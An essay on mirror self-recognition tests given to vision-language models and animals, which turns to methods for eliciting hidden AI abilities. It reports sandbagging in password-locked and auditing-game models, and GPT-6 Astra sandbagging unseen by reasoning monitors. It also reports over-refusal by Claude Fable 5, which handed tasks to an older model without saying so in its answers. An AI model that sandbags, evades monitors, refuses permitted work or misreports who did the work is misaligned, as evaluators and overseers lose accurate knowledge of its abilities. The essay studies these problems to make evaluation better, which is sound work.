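In 2026, two groups of researchers gave mirror tests to vision-language models, which take images as well as text. The models controlled bodies in simulated rooms, and the researchers could tell them what to do. In April, *MirrorBench* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 18 models could move a hand to a mark on their own body. In May, *MIRROR on the Wall* (Ziliotto, Beneduce and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eight models could work out the colour of their own body from its reflection.

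### Reaching for a mark

Guo and colleagues placed a marked body in front of a mirror and let the model move a hand in six directions. After each move, the model received a new picture from a fixed camera. It succeeded if the hand came close enough to the mark within a limited number of moves, ten more than the shortest route needed. Each model made about 66 attempts at each of four levels. The scenes stayed the same, and only the instructions changed:

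- At level 0, the instructions mentioned the mirror and gave a full template for reasoning about it step by step.
- At level 1, they mentioned the mirror but gave no template.
- At level 2, they did not mention the mirror.
- At level 3, they mentioned neither the mirror nor the fact that the mark was on the model's own body.

The table shows how often five of the models succeeded.

| Model | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
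|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 9% | 0% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 24% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-4.5V | 31% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 19% | 27% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 17% | 8% | 0% | 0% |

People who used the same pictures and moves succeeded every time, and a program that moved at random succeeded in 1.5% of attempts. None of the 18 models succeeded at level 2. Gemini succeeded twice at level 3, or in 3% of attempts, which is about what luck would produce.

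The fall between levels 1 and 2 is the most informative result. Claude reached the mark in about a quarter of the scenes when it knew there was a mirror, so in those scenes it could see the mark and steer the hand well enough. It failed in all of them when the instructions left the mirror out. Either it could not work out for itself that it was looking at a reflection, or it never considered the possibility. (Whether the level 0 template gives away part of the answer is a separate problem. It did not obviously help GPT-4.1.)

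Guo and colleagues also recorded the share of moves that brought the hand closer to the mark. For Claude, it fell from 62% at level 1 to 27% at level 2, well below the 49% for random moves. On average, its hand finished a level 2 attempt about twice as far from the mark as it started. The researchers explain that a confused model steers towards the body in the mirror instead of its own, much as the marmosets tried to eat chocolate off the glass.

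This explanation is plausible for Claude, which mostly moved the right way when it knew about the mirror. It is less convincing for the weaker models, because a model that repeats one move whatever it sees can also end up far from the mark. LLaVA-1.5-7B at level 1 and Qwen2.5-VL-7B at level 0 got the same scores on every measure to three decimal places, which would be unlikely if either was responding to the pictures.

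Many failures at level 0 were near misses. Claude's hand had covered 86% of the distance on average at its closest, so allowing more moves would probably have turned some failures into successes. Claude reached the mark in 54% of attempts with a human body and 17% with a robot body. Most models did worse with robots, perhaps because they had seen far more pictures of people in training, as Guo and colleagues suggest. But Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with robots at this level, and only 18 scenes had robots.

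### Finding out one's own colour

Ziliotto and colleagues showed each model a room from the viewpoint of a humanoid robot that could not see its own body directly. The room contained an unlabelled mirror and three coloured cubes, one of which matched the robot's body. They told the model to identify its own colour "using mirror evidence" and then select the matching cube. It had 100 steps to walk, turn and finish. At every step, it also had to describe the view, give its reasoning and fill in a field for its identification.

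The researchers then varied the task by removing the mirror, telling the model the wrong colour for its body, or adding up to six other moving robots. Each model made 21 attempts under each condition, and a model that picked a cube at random would be right a third of the time.

| Condition | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen 3.6 Plus | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Ministral 3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
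| Mirror | 90% | 71% | 52% | 43% | 10% |
| No mirror | 52% | 14% | 19% | 38% | 0% |
| Mirror and false hint | 14% | 43% | 52% | 38% | 24% |
| Mirror and other robots | 67% | 67% | 38% | 71% | 33% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 15 times with other robots in the room and nine times without them, even though with the others present it had to work out which reflection was its own. With so few attempts, a difference this small could easily be due to chance.

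Removing the mirror is the most important control, because a model that still succeeds must be guessing or using an unintended clue. Without a mirror, Claude picked the right cube in 11 of 21 attempts. Random guessing would do at least that well about 6% of the time, so one such result among the eight models tested is not very surprising. Claude did clearly better with the mirror, so it was probably using the reflection.

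Low scores in this control are harder to interpret because the instructions told models to keep exploring if they were uncertain. Without a mirror, a model that followed them faithfully would never choose a cube and would score zero. GPT-5.1 chose at step 98 on average, while Gemini 2.5 Pro chose after about 15 steps. Gemini therefore scored higher partly because it guessed more readily.

The false hint had the largest effect on Claude, whose successes fell from 19 to three, although the mirror came into view in every attempt. Ziliotto and colleagues conclude that models often trust a false statement over the visual evidence available to them. They are right, but this isn't evidence that Claude could not read its reflection, which it had done under the plain condition. The hint came in the first line of the system prompt, the standing instructions that developers train models to respect,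 and a robot that cannot see its own body has some reason to believe what its operator says about that body. This condition probably gave many false negatives as a test of whether Claude can recognise itself in a mirror.

### Finding the step that failed

Ziliotto and colleagues recorded whether a model chose the right cube and which steps it completed along the way. The simulator logged whether the mirror came into view before the model chose, and the model's written answers showed whether it had named the right colour. The table gives the number of attempts, out of 21, in which each model reached each step in the plain mirror condition.

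| Model | Mirror came into view | Named the right colour at least once | Chose a cube | Chose the right cube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20 | 21 | 21 | 19 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 21 | 19 | 15 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 19 | 17 | 21 | 11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16 | 16 | 21 | 9 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 18 | 14 | 3 | 2 |

Ministral named the right colour in 14 attempts with the mirror and two without it, so it was getting information from its reflection. In 18 attempts it ran out of steps without choosing a cube, and it was right in two of the three attempts it finished. If the researchers had recorded only the last column, Ministral would have seemed almost incapable of recognising itself.

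Ziliotto and colleagues write that failures such as Ministral's come from not extracting and using what the mirror shows. But Ministral's trouble came mostly after it had extracted the colour. It may have been unable to find its way to the cube, which would be a lack of ability, though not the ability that the test is meant to measure. Or it may have kept exploring because the instructions told it to do so when uncertain, which would be excessive caution.

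Gemini 2.5 Pro failed differently. It chose a cube in every attempt, after 24 steps on average. It chose the wrong one in 12 attempts, even though it had named the right colour at some point in 16. It might have done better if it had checked its answer before choosing. An evaluator would therefore need to make different changes to improve each model's score, perhaps helping Ministral navigate and asking Gemini to look again.

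These records show that the mirror was in the model's field of view, but not that the model noticed it. A model can also name the right colour by luck. Claude named a colour before the mirror came into view in 62% of attempts, and in at least one attempt it named the right colour without the mirror ever coming into view. A better measure would count only the correct answers that a model gives after seeing the mirror and keeps until the end.

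Even so, this is more than most experimenters know about an animal that ignores a mark.

### Newer models and other mirror tasks

Guo and colleagues tested models from 2025 and earlier, and the newest that Ziliotto and colleagues tested came out in early 2026. Nobody appears to have published results for newer models on either benchmark, so these scores may well understate what current models can do. Several later studies used mirrors in other tasks, with mixed results.

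Simply interpreting a reflection is still hard for AI models. In October 2026, *When Depth Lies* (Yin, Guo and colleagues) asked ten models questions about photographs that contained mirrors and other reflective surfaces, such as which real object a reflection belonged to. Gemini 3.8 Flash did best, with 40% of answers right, and GPT-5.4 got 32%. People got 85% with the photographs alone and 91% when they also had distance measurements. The researchers had marked the reflective areas for the models, so the models' errors did not come from failing to find the mirrors.

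*MirrorQA* (2026) reports a similar gap in judging left and right from the point of view of the person in the picture. The best model got 65% of answers right, compared with 99% for people. A model with this weakness could recognize itself in the mirror and still move its hand the wrong way.

Robots have done better when they only needed the mirror to find something. *Being-M0.7* (October 2026) reported that a real humanoid robot used a reflection to locate and pick up a hidden toy in all five trials, though this is a small sample. It did equally well when it could see the toy directly. Finding an object with a mirror doesn't require self-recognition, since marmosets can also find food this way.

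The strongest model in any of these studies is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November 2026, *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues) tested it by having it control a simulated robot through eight tasks, such as stacking blocks and folding clothes. It succeeded in 65% of attempts without a mirror, 62.5% with one mirror, 52.5% with two and 47.5% on a mirrored tabletop. Across the three mirror conditions, its success rate fell by an average of about 11 percentage points, while the rates of four specialised robot programs fell by 41 to 57 points.

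A mirror is also an obstacle, so Liu and colleagues replaced the upright mirrors with matte panels of the same shape for two of the specialised programs. With two mirrors, one program failed 25 attempts that it completed with the panels, and the reverse happened twice. For the other program, the figures were 42 and three. The reflections must therefore have caused much of the difficulty. The researchers did not repeat this control with Astra. It touched the mirrors in 85% of its attempts when there were two, so its smaller losses may have come more from collisions than from reflections.

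Astra was also good at correcting itself. When Liu and colleagues placed a T-shaped block against a mirror, so that the block and its reflection looked like one object, Astra pushed the two apart in all 15 attempts. The specialised programs did so in 8 of 45 and 18 of 45 attempts. Astra often changed its approach after touching the mirror, which suggests that it had noticed its mistake.

Telling Astra about the mirror did not help in a very small test. The researchers hid some cups and blocks behind a panel so that the main camera showed only their reflections. Astra completed the task in one of five attempts with the ordinary instructions, none of five with a brief hint that it was seeing reflections, and one of five with a longer explanation. The robot's wrist cameras still showed some of the real objects, and Astra touched the real cups every time, so it may not have needed the hint. These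 results can't show whether Astra would pass Guo and colleagues' test at level 2, where knowing about the mirror seemed to matter most.

### How these tests differ from the doll-cleaning test

Nobody asked the toddlers in the classic test to touch the mark. At every level, however, Guo and colleagues gave their models the task of reaching it, and Ziliotto and colleagues stated the goal in all of the conditions described so far. A missing instruction therefore cannot explain any failures, although the models might still have been careless or given up too early.

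Guo and colleagues varied the information they gave the models. Their level 3 is the closest to the doll-cleaning test's request to clean "the face". Their design has an advantage over the 1996 comparison of two groups of children because they gave every model the same scenes at every level.

Ziliotto and colleagues ran one more condition in which they did not state the goal. They filled the mirrored room with other robots and clutter, and told the model to explore and "observe distractor robots". The model still had to fill in the field for its identification, but the published instructions never explained that this meant its own colour. They counted an attempt as a success if the model's final answer gave that colour. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 48% of attempts, GPT-5.1 in 24% and the other six models in fewer than 20%. In most failures, the model did not commit to any colour.

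Ziliotto and colleagues see this as evidence that self-recognition fails when other objects partly block the reflection. They may be right, but the models may also have failed because they did not know that anyone wanted their colour. Claude never gave the right colour before its last step, but did so at that step in ten of 21 attempts. In some of those ten, it may have worked out the answer earlier and seen no reason to give it. A fairer comparison would keep the cluttered room and change only the instructions, asking for the model's own colour in half of the attempts.

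## Which methods recover an ability known to be hidden?

When Claude failed to give its own colour in the cluttered room, nobody knew whether it had worked the colour out, so nobody could tell whether a better prompt would have helped. Asendorpf and colleagues had the same problem with the 16 children who failed even after the tissue and the request. The doll-cleaning test may also have missed some children who recognised themselves, but the researchers could not count them.

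With AI models, researchers can count how often an elicitation method misses a hidden ability. They take a model that they know has an ability but doesn't show it, apply the method, and measure how much of the ability comes back. If the score stays low, the method has missed an ability that the model has.

### Indifferent, refusing or failing on purpose

How well a method works should depend on why the model fails. An indifferent model could do the task well, but nothing in the prompt disposes it to. A model trained to refuse will decline tasks that its developer considers dangerous. A sandbagging model underperforms on purpose, perhaps so that testers will rate it as harmless.

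The doll-cleaning test worked through a demonstration and a clear request. These should usually be enough for an indifferent model, which only needs to be shown the task and told to do it properly. They are less likely to work on a model trained to refuse, because recognizing the request is what triggers the refusal. A sandbagging model also recognizes the task, and it can ignore a solved example in its prompt as easily as it ignores the instructions.

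Most of the success in recovering hidden abilities has come from fine-tuning, in which evaluators train a finished model further on a small set of solved examples. This is a stronger use of the examples than just showing them to the model, because it changes the model itself. The experimenter in Munich could show a child how to clean a face, but she had no equivalent of fine-tuning.

### Models with a password

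Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, introduced a way to measure that success. A password-locked model performs well when its prompt contains a certain password and much worse when it doesn't. Researchers use the password to measure the hidden ability, then take it away and try to recover the ability without it. They can express the result as a share of the gap:

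share recovered = (score after the method − score without the password) / (score with the password − score without the password)

Suppose a model gets 30% of problems right without the password and 70% with it. A method that raises its score to 60% has recovered three-quarters of the gap.

Greenblatt and colleagues call an ability hidden if some reasonable prompt would bring it out but the tester doesn't know which one. A reasonable prompt must not supply the ability itself. For example, a tester may ask a model to translate French words as a professional translator would, but may not put a French dictionary in the prompt.

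The researchers locked fairly small models on several tasks, including programming, mathematics and multiple-choice questions. When the answers were long, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a single letter carries less information than a full solution and is easier to memorise. The multiple-choice prompts already included a correctly answered question, but the locked models still did badly, as the researchers had intended. So putting an example in the prompt can fail to recover an ability that training on examples would recover.

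The demonstrations had to be good. When the researchers trained the locked models on a weaker model's answers, the locked models did better than the weaker model but often remained far below their hidden ability, however many answers they were given. This is a serious problem if a model is better at a task than anyone who could write demonstrations for it. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that the same problem weakens an evaluation for which Anthropic fine-tuned Claude 3 on an earlier Claude's answers.

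If nobody can write a good answer but somebody can recognise one, the evaluator can reward the model for correct answers. This recovered most of the hidden performance in programming but was less reliable overall, and it did worse in mathematics, where the locked models were rarely right. A reward can only strengthen correct answers that the model already gives, so the evaluator would have nothing to reward if a model failed on purpose every time. In one version, the model wrote 640 answers per round and the researchers trained it on the best 64. A model that is right 1% of the time would produce about six correct answers per round. If it were right once in 10,000 attempts, about 94% of rounds would have no correct answers.

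In a talk, *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation*, one of the researchers took the results as a slight reason to worry less about sandbagging. "Slight" seems right because a password is a simple condition, and Greenblatt and colleagues warn that real models may hide abilities for more complicated reasons. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, likewise caution that success on easily unlocked models may overstate how good a method is.

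### Two teams and five models

Greenblatt and colleagues knew that all of their locked models were hiding an ability. Evaluators normally don't know whether a model is doing this, so they can wrongly accuse a harmless model as well as miss a sandbagging one. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic, therefore included both kinds of model in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. They set up a game between two teams of three or four people.

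One team prepared five models. Two were sandbagging, meaning they did at least ten percentage points better on some test with a password than without it. The other three were harmless, although two had odd habits such as switching languages mid-answer. A second team, the testers, had to work out which models were sandbagging and on which tests. The tests covered reasoning, programming, computer security, difficult science questions and noughts and crosses. For comparison, the testers had a weaker model they knew to be harmless.

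The testers first spent up to 160 working hours reading the models' answers, trying different prompts and examining internal activity. They then had another 80 hours in which they could also fine-tune the models on up to 16 correct solutions for each test. For each stage, the table shows how likely they thought it was that a model was sandbagging.

| Model | Was it sandbagging? | Estimate before fine-tuning | Estimate after fine-tuning |
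|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Yes, on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Yes, on security only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | No | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | No | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | No | 95% | 95% |

To win, the testers had to put the probability of sandbagging at 90% or more for every sandbagging model and at 50% or less for every harmless one. They were right about one model before fine-tuning and two afterwards, no better than tossing a coin for each. The rule rewarded extreme estimates, so the testers were probably less confident than their estimates suggest.

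Before fine-tuning, the testers declared Cedar the only model fit for release, because its wrong answers looked like the ordinary mistakes of a weaker model. They were highly suspicious of Yew, which was actually the harmless comparison model. Yew appeared to be a larger model than it was, so they expected more of it and thought it was faking its real limits. Evaluators who overestimate a model can therefore conclude that it is hiding abilities it doesn't have.

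Prompting misled the testers more than anything else they tried. They added solved examples and sixteen other things, including Bible verses, to the prompt, hoping that sandbagging models would improve more than harmless ones. But some harmless models improved more than Cedar did. This is consistent with the uneven effects of motivational prompts on ordinary models, so a jump in score after a new prompt is poor evidence that a model was holding back on purpose.

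Probes did better. The testers trained them to recognise the internal activity of a model told to play a dishonest character, and the probes gave clearly raised readings for Cedar on many tests. But they also reacted to harmless habits, such as Baobab's frequent use of double negatives, and the testers did not trust them enough to change their verdict on Cedar.

The testers had done better in a practice game with five simpler models. They caught one of the two sandbagging models, became moderately suspicious of the other and accused none of the harmless ones. Their methods had some value, but they failed against a team that was trying to beat them.

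### What one correct answer recovered

Fine-tuning on a single correct solution restored Cedar's performance on the tests where it was sandbagging. Cedar improved most on the tests where it had hidden the most ability, and this persuaded the testers.

They did not have time to try the same training on Oak's security test. The researchers tried it after the game, and Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points. The password had raised it by only 13 points, so the share recovered was about 270%. A figure that far above 100% means the training did more than undo the sandbagging, and it may have taught Oak something about the task.

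During the game, the testers had fine-tuned Oak only on other tests. Its security score did not change, and they lowered their estimate that it was sandbagging from 93% to 49%. This made their estimate less accurate, because they took the failure of a weak method as evidence that Oak was not sandbagging. For Cedar, which was sandbagging on many tests, training on one science question had raised the security score by 17 points. Oak was hiding only one ability, and training on other tests did not reveal it.

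Harmless models sometimes improved too. Baobab gained ten points on the science questions, so the testers kept accusing it. In noughts and crosses, most models rose to nearly 100% because their opponent always played the same way and they could copy one winning game move for move. This gain doesn't show that the models could play well before.

The testers may have added to the false alarms by testing each model after different amounts of training and keeping the best score, which is partly luck. If a model's true rate is 50% on a test of 100 questions, the best of five independent scores would average about six points too high. Scores from successive stages of training are not independent, so the real effect was probably smaller, but it still makes a ten-point gain in a harmless model less surprising.

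Taylor and colleagues conclude that recovering an ability may be easier than proving that the model was hiding it. An evaluator who wants to detect sandbagging must explain why the score rose, but one who wants to know how dangerous the model is needs only the higher score. Similarly, an experimenter who wants to know how many toddlers recognise themselves doesn't need to settle why the nine children in Munich held back. Taylor and colleagues therefore advise developers to train models on correct answers to the test tasks before relying on the results, whether or not they suspect sandbagging. This is sensible if the developer can get correct answers and remembers that training may also teach the model abilities it didn't already have.

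Taylor and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a few examples was enough to recover the hidden abilities. Hofstätter and colleagues found the same with password-locked models in *The Elicitation Game* (2025). The two groups got different results from training models to stop refusing harmful requests, a method that requires no correct answers to the test. Taylor and colleagues report that this had worked for Hofstätter's group, but in their own game it improved none of the models and lowered most scores. They suggest that earlier researchers often used training material closer to the test questions.

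After the game, the researchers also added random noise to the models' weights (the numbers a model learns in training), hoping to disrupt whatever was holding the score down. The best score with noise averaged 9% above the score without it on tasks where the models were sandbagging, and 4% above on tasks where they were performing well. This difference was too small and inconsistent to identify a sandbagging model.

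### How far the game can be trusted

Taylor and colleagues studied ten models in the two games and only one team of testers, so they give no general rates of success. Both sandbagging models in the final game were versions of the same Llama model, and all the tests had clear right answers. For open-ended work such as research, a perfect demonstration may be impossible to supply.

The models also had no reason to sandbag. They had learnt a habit of doing badly under certain conditions, and Taylor and colleagues place them between an ordinary model that nobody has prompted well and a scheming one. A model that underperformed to protect some goal might reveal this by writing down its reasoning, or might recognise the fine-tuning and resist it. The experiment does not show which is more likely.

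OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model could sandbag, or deliberately underperform, in evaluations without alerting the monitors that read its written reasoning. OpenAI's researchers had pushed it to evade the monitors, so this is evidence of an ability but not of a tendency to use it. Still, evaluators can no longer count on catching a sandbagging model by reading its reasoning.

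Fine-tuning is the most widely adopted method, according to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026). Researchers have also tried changing a model's internal activity while it answers, without training it. Pushing the activity in a chosen direction had failed in earlier work, but *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) describes a version that sets part of the activity to the value found in an honest reference. On eleven password-locked models, this recovered 94 to 101% of the performance gap, about as much as fine-tuning.

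Settings found with school science questions also brought out hidden knowledge of hazardous subjects, so a tester may not need correct answers to dangerous questions. But the right settings depended on what had caused the sandbagging, and a tester who did not know the cause might choose the wrong ones. The tester also needs access to the model's internals. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) notes of two similar methods that fine-tuning already works when the tester has the weights. The newer methods are therefore most useful when the tester lacks good demonstrations for fine-tuning.

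### Models that refuse

Refusals also cause false negatives, because tests of dangerous abilities consist of requests that models learn to refuse. If the evaluator counts each refusal as a failure, a model able to do every task on the test could score zero.

This also affects tests unrelated to danger. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 refused about 35% of the long tasks in the benchmark Agents' Last Exam. It flagged science questions as cybersecurity or biology and handed them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The handover appeared in a separate log, not in the answer, so an evaluator who read only the answers could have credited Claude Fable 5 with Claude Opus 4.8's work.

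Suppose a model could solve 60% of the tasks on a test but refuses 35% of them, whatever their difficulty. If refusals count as failures, it scores 39%. Leaving out the refused tasks would restore the 60%, but only if those tasks are as hard as the rest. Fable 5's evaluators compared models both on the tasks Fable 5 completed alone and on the full set, which is a reasonable compromise.

A model may refuse nearly every test of a dangerous ability, so developers also test a "helpful-only" version that lacks the usual safeguards. Anthropic reports that the finished Claude Opus 5 refused to run a simulated campaign of covert political influence, which left open whether it could have done so. The helpful-only version fell well short of the ability needed to run one by itself. This is much better evidence of inability because it rules out refusal, the main alternative explanation. Anthropic's *System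 Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the helpful-only version of this later model was more capable at the same kind of task, a change that comparing the finished models' refusals could not have revealed.

A system card is the document a developer publishes about a model's abilities and risks when releasing it. Anthropic explains in its September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that refusals tended to lower the scores on several tests of help with biological and chemical weapons. It therefore took several of the published scores from an earlier helpful-only version.

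Even that version occasionally refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the biology tasks, though Anthropic believes that this did not significantly affect its conclusions. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* found that openly available helpful-only models also did not comply fully with a standard set of harmful requests. An evaluator should therefore count refusals in the helpful-only version too.

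Removing the safeguards may also change a model in other ways. The people who tested Mythos 5.1 for weapons work noticed that it gave overoptimistic plans, guessed at quantities and made scaling errors that users without expertise failed to catch. Anthropic also saw some of these faults in the finished model, but says they may be more pronounced in the helpful-only version. If so, the helpful-only version, which is meant to reveal the model's full ability, might be a worse assistant than the finished model.

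How much a false negative matters depends on the decision. Anthropic already assumes that Mythos 5.1 could significantly help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons, and it applies safeguards on that basis, so a false negative there would change little. It would matter more for Anthropic's conclusion that the model could not replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons, which rests partly on the model's poor judgement and tendency to make mistakes. The automated tests for that conclusion used the finished model, so faults peculiar to the helpful-only version could not affect the results, but refusals or other underperformance could.

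The result can also depend on who asks the questions. Three chemistry experts rated how much Mythos 5.1 helped them. Two found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it zero, meaning it offered nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search. The experts may have had different standards or asked in different ways. Anthropic's own scientists found that they needed subject expertise to phrase questions that drew out useful information. With so few experts, one unproductive set of questions could lower the overall result considerably.

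A helpful-only version also does not by itself prevent sandbagging. When Taylor and colleagues trained Cedar and Oak to stop refusing, refusals fell almost to zero, but the hidden abilities stayed hidden. To guard against both refusal and sandbagging, an evaluator would have to remove the refusals and then fine-tune the model on correct solutions to the dangerous tasks. Few people could write such solutions for new weapons, and those who could would have good reasons not to.

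## When does help create an ability instead of revealing one?

If a model passes a test after an evaluator trains it on correct solutions, a sceptic can object that the training taught it the ability. The same objection applies to any test in which the subject gets help, including the doll-cleaning test, because enough help might make anyone pass. Gallup raised it about trained monkeys in Scientific American's *Monkeys Seem to Recognize Their Reflections*, asking whether raising people's IQ scores by teaching them the answers would make them more intelligent.

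Help can reveal an ability the subject already had, create one it lacked, or teach it to pass the test without the ability. The doll-cleaning test probably did not create self-recognition, because the nine children in Munich changed their response within moments. They might, however, have learnt from the doll to wipe a face on request. Training that lasts for days or weeks could have any of these effects, and psychologists disagree about which it had in pigeons and monkeys.

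### Pigeons with a dot under a bib

In 1981 the psychologists Robert Epstein and B. F. Skinner and their colleague Robert Lanza reported that three pigeons had passed a modified mark test. They had first taught the birds two separate habits. *On Pigeons and People* (Epstein, 1981) puts this training at 10 or 15 hours over ten days.

1. With no mirror in the chamber, they stuck blue dots on parts of the pigeon's body that it could see, and gave it food for pecking them.
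2. They then added a mirror and rewarded the pigeon for pecking blue dots on the walls and floor. Later they only flashed each dot briefly, and finally they flashed it only while the pigeon faced the mirror, so the bird had to turn and peck the place where the dot had been. They never put a dot on its body during this stage.
3. For the test, they stuck a dot on the pigeon's breast and hung a white bib round its neck. A pigeon standing upright could see the dot in the mirror, but the bib covered the dot as soon as the bird lowered its head to look.

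None of the pigeons pecked towards the dot while the mirror was covered. Within seconds of seeing the mirror, each began to bob and peck at the part of the bib that hid the dot. Epstein and Koerner (1986) report in *The Self-Concept and Other Daemons* that independent observers counted 29 of these responses in three minutes, although the birds got no food for them. One pigeon also wore the bib without a dot, and it made no such response with the mirror covered or uncovered. The pigeons responded more than ten times as often as Gallup's chimpanzees had, which is unsurprising after training that rewarded them for pecking at dots.

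The researchers' paper, quoted in Nautilus' *When does a consciousness test not test for consciousness*, concludes that nobody should attribute the result to a pigeon's "self-awareness". They were arguing against Gallup that if two simple habits are enough for a pigeon to pass, a chimpanzee might pass for the same reason, and psychologists would not need a "self-concept" to explain it.

Epstein and Koerner also answer the objection that chimpanzees and children pass without any training. They reply that both have learnt far more than the pigeons had, though without a teacher. A chimpanzee cleaning its teeth in front of a mirror sees its hand move and feels the food come loose, so it gradually learns to guide its hand by the reflection. This is plausible, but as they admit, a history that explains a pigeon's behaviour need not explain a child's. They add that their explanation would be less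 credible if a chimpanzee or child passed without having acquired both habits.

The training seems to have created an ability to find things with a mirror. A pigeon with that ability can find a dot on its breast the same way it finds a dot on the wall, without needing to recognise itself. The birds went beyond what they had practised, but the result still looks like a false positive for self-recognition.

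Researchers also disagree about whether the result can be replicated. The 2008 magpie study, *Mirror-Induced Behavior in the Magpie (Pica pica)*, says that the pigeons' behaviour only superficially resembles passing the test and that others could not replicate it. According to Epstein and Koerner, however, the researchers who failed had trouble training their two pigeons and gave up on one after nearly a year, whereas Cheney succeeded with all four of his in 1984. Parishar and colleagues describe a later success by Uchino and Watanabe, who also rewarded pigeons for pecking marks on their bodies. Pigeons can probably learn the behaviour, but how easily depends on the trainer.

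### Monkeys that went on using the mirror

Ordinary experience with mirrors did little to help Gallup's macaques recognize themselves. He told Scientific American that he had kept two of them with a mirror for 15 years. When people came into the room, the monkeys saw them in the mirror and turned to face them, but never seemed to understand what they were seeing when they looked at themselves.

In 2015 Chang, Gong and colleagues tried training macaques instead. They fixed each monkey's head in front of a mirror, shone a stinging laser on its face, and gave it food for touching the spot. After 12 to 38 days, five of seven monkeys could use the mirror to touch an odourless mark on their faces. Gallup objected that they were only doing what thousands of trials had taught them. A monkey could have passed by following a simple rule given in Smithsonian Magazine, which is to touch its own face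 if the "other" monkey has a red spot on its face.

The same team's later experiment largely removed this problem, because the monkeys never practised on their own faces. *Monkeys Show Spontaneous Mirror Self-Recognition After Learning Precise Instrumental Mirror Use* (Chinese Academy of Sciences, 2017) describes how the researchers trained three monkeys to touch a spot of harmless laser light on a board beside them, where they could see the spot only in the mirror. When the researchers later moved the light to the monkeys' faces, all three touched the right place. The monkeys also passed the standard test with dye, in the training chair and in their home cages.

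So far, this resembles the pigeons' training with dots on the wall and has the same weakness, since the monkeys may have found the spot on their faces just as they had found the one on the board. But in both experiments, trained monkeys also used mirrors unprompted to look at parts of their bodies they could not normally see, and those in the first experiment pulled at the hair on their faces and heads. Untrained monkeys did not do this, and Smithsonian Magazine reports that the difference lasted for at least a year.

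Liu, Liu and Huang (2017), in *Spontaneous expression of mirror self-recognition in monkeys*, describe a further check from the second experiment, in which a trained and an untrained monkey shared a cage with either a sheet of glass or a mirror between them. The monkeys reacted to each other socially through the glass, but at the mirror the trained monkeys explored their own bodies more than the untrained ones did. The simple rule about red spots cannot explain this, because it would not lead a monkey to inspect itself when it had no spot.

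According to Gong, monkeys have the "hardware" for self-recognition but need training to acquire the "software". The Chinese Academy of Sciences suggests that untrained monkeys may fail because they cannot connect what they see in a mirror with what they feel in their bodies, not because they lack bodily self-consciousness. In Popular Science's *The test used to see if animals are self-aware*, the primate researcher Annika Paukner found the 2017 paper the most convincing she had seen, but thought the monkeys' understanding of mirrors had changed and not necessarily their sense of themselves. The researchers had continued the training for about two weeks after the monkeys stopped making mistakes, and she suspects this extra practice taught the monkeys how mirrors work.

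The unprompted behaviour is good evidence that the trained monkeys had learnt more than how to pass a test, but weak evidence about what they could do before. If a child picks up books without being asked after she has been taught to read, nobody concludes that she could read all along. The training most likely created mirror self-recognition in these monkeys, perhaps by building on a sense of their own bodies that they already had. If so, their earlier failures correctly showed that they lacked mirror self-recognition, but would have been false negatives if the test had been used to measure that more basic sense.

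A study of one Japanese macaque makes it less likely that such monkeys are only working for food. In *Neural Evidence of Mirror Self-Recognition in the Secondary Somatosensory Cortex of Macaque*, an experimenter gently touched the monkey and moved her limbs in front of a full-length mirror, and never rewarded her for touching herself. After two weeks, she could touch a laser spot that she saw only in the mirror, and she groomed parts of her body she could not see directly. The procedure was still a kind of teaching, because she saw each touch in the mirror as she felt it. The kind of help also matters, since the capuchins that researchers had rewarded for touching marks still failed the mirror test.

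### Four checks on what the help did

An evaluator who has helped an AI model pass a test faces the same three possibilities. Four checks can help tell them apart.

| Check | Help revealed the ability | Help created the ability | Help taught only how to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many examples did the model need? | One or a few | Usually many | Few, if it could copy them |
| Does the gain extend to new problems? | Yes, even to unrelated ones in some cases | Yes, to related ones | No |
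| Does a comparison model that lacks the ability gain as much? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Does success vanish without the evidence needed for the answer? | Yes | Yes | Often not |

A few examples cannot contain much of a difficult skill. The answers to 16 multiple-choice questions with four options each hold at most 32 bits of information, about as much as four typed letters. If a model goes from failing chemistry to expert performance after training on them, it must have had most of the ability already. But a small number of examples is little evidence of existing ability if the test repeats them, as it did when Taylor and colleagues' models copied one winning game of noughts and crosses.

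Testing a model on new problems shows whether it has merely memorised answers, but not whether the skill is new. The pigeons and the 2017 macaques found marks in places where they had never practised with a mirror, using a skill they had just been taught. A gain in an unrelated subject is better evidence that the ability was already there. For example, one science question raised Cedar's security score, and it could hardly have taught Cedar computer security.

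A comparison model is useful only if it lacks the ability but learns as quickly as the model under test. A smaller model may fail to benefit from the examples because it learns more slowly. The best comparison would be a second copy of the same model, trained from the start without any text on the subject. If 16 solutions helped both copies equally, they would have taught the skill, and if they helped only the copy trained on the subject, they would have revealed a skill it already had. Training a second copy of a large model would be very expensive, so evaluators usually have to use a less similar model.

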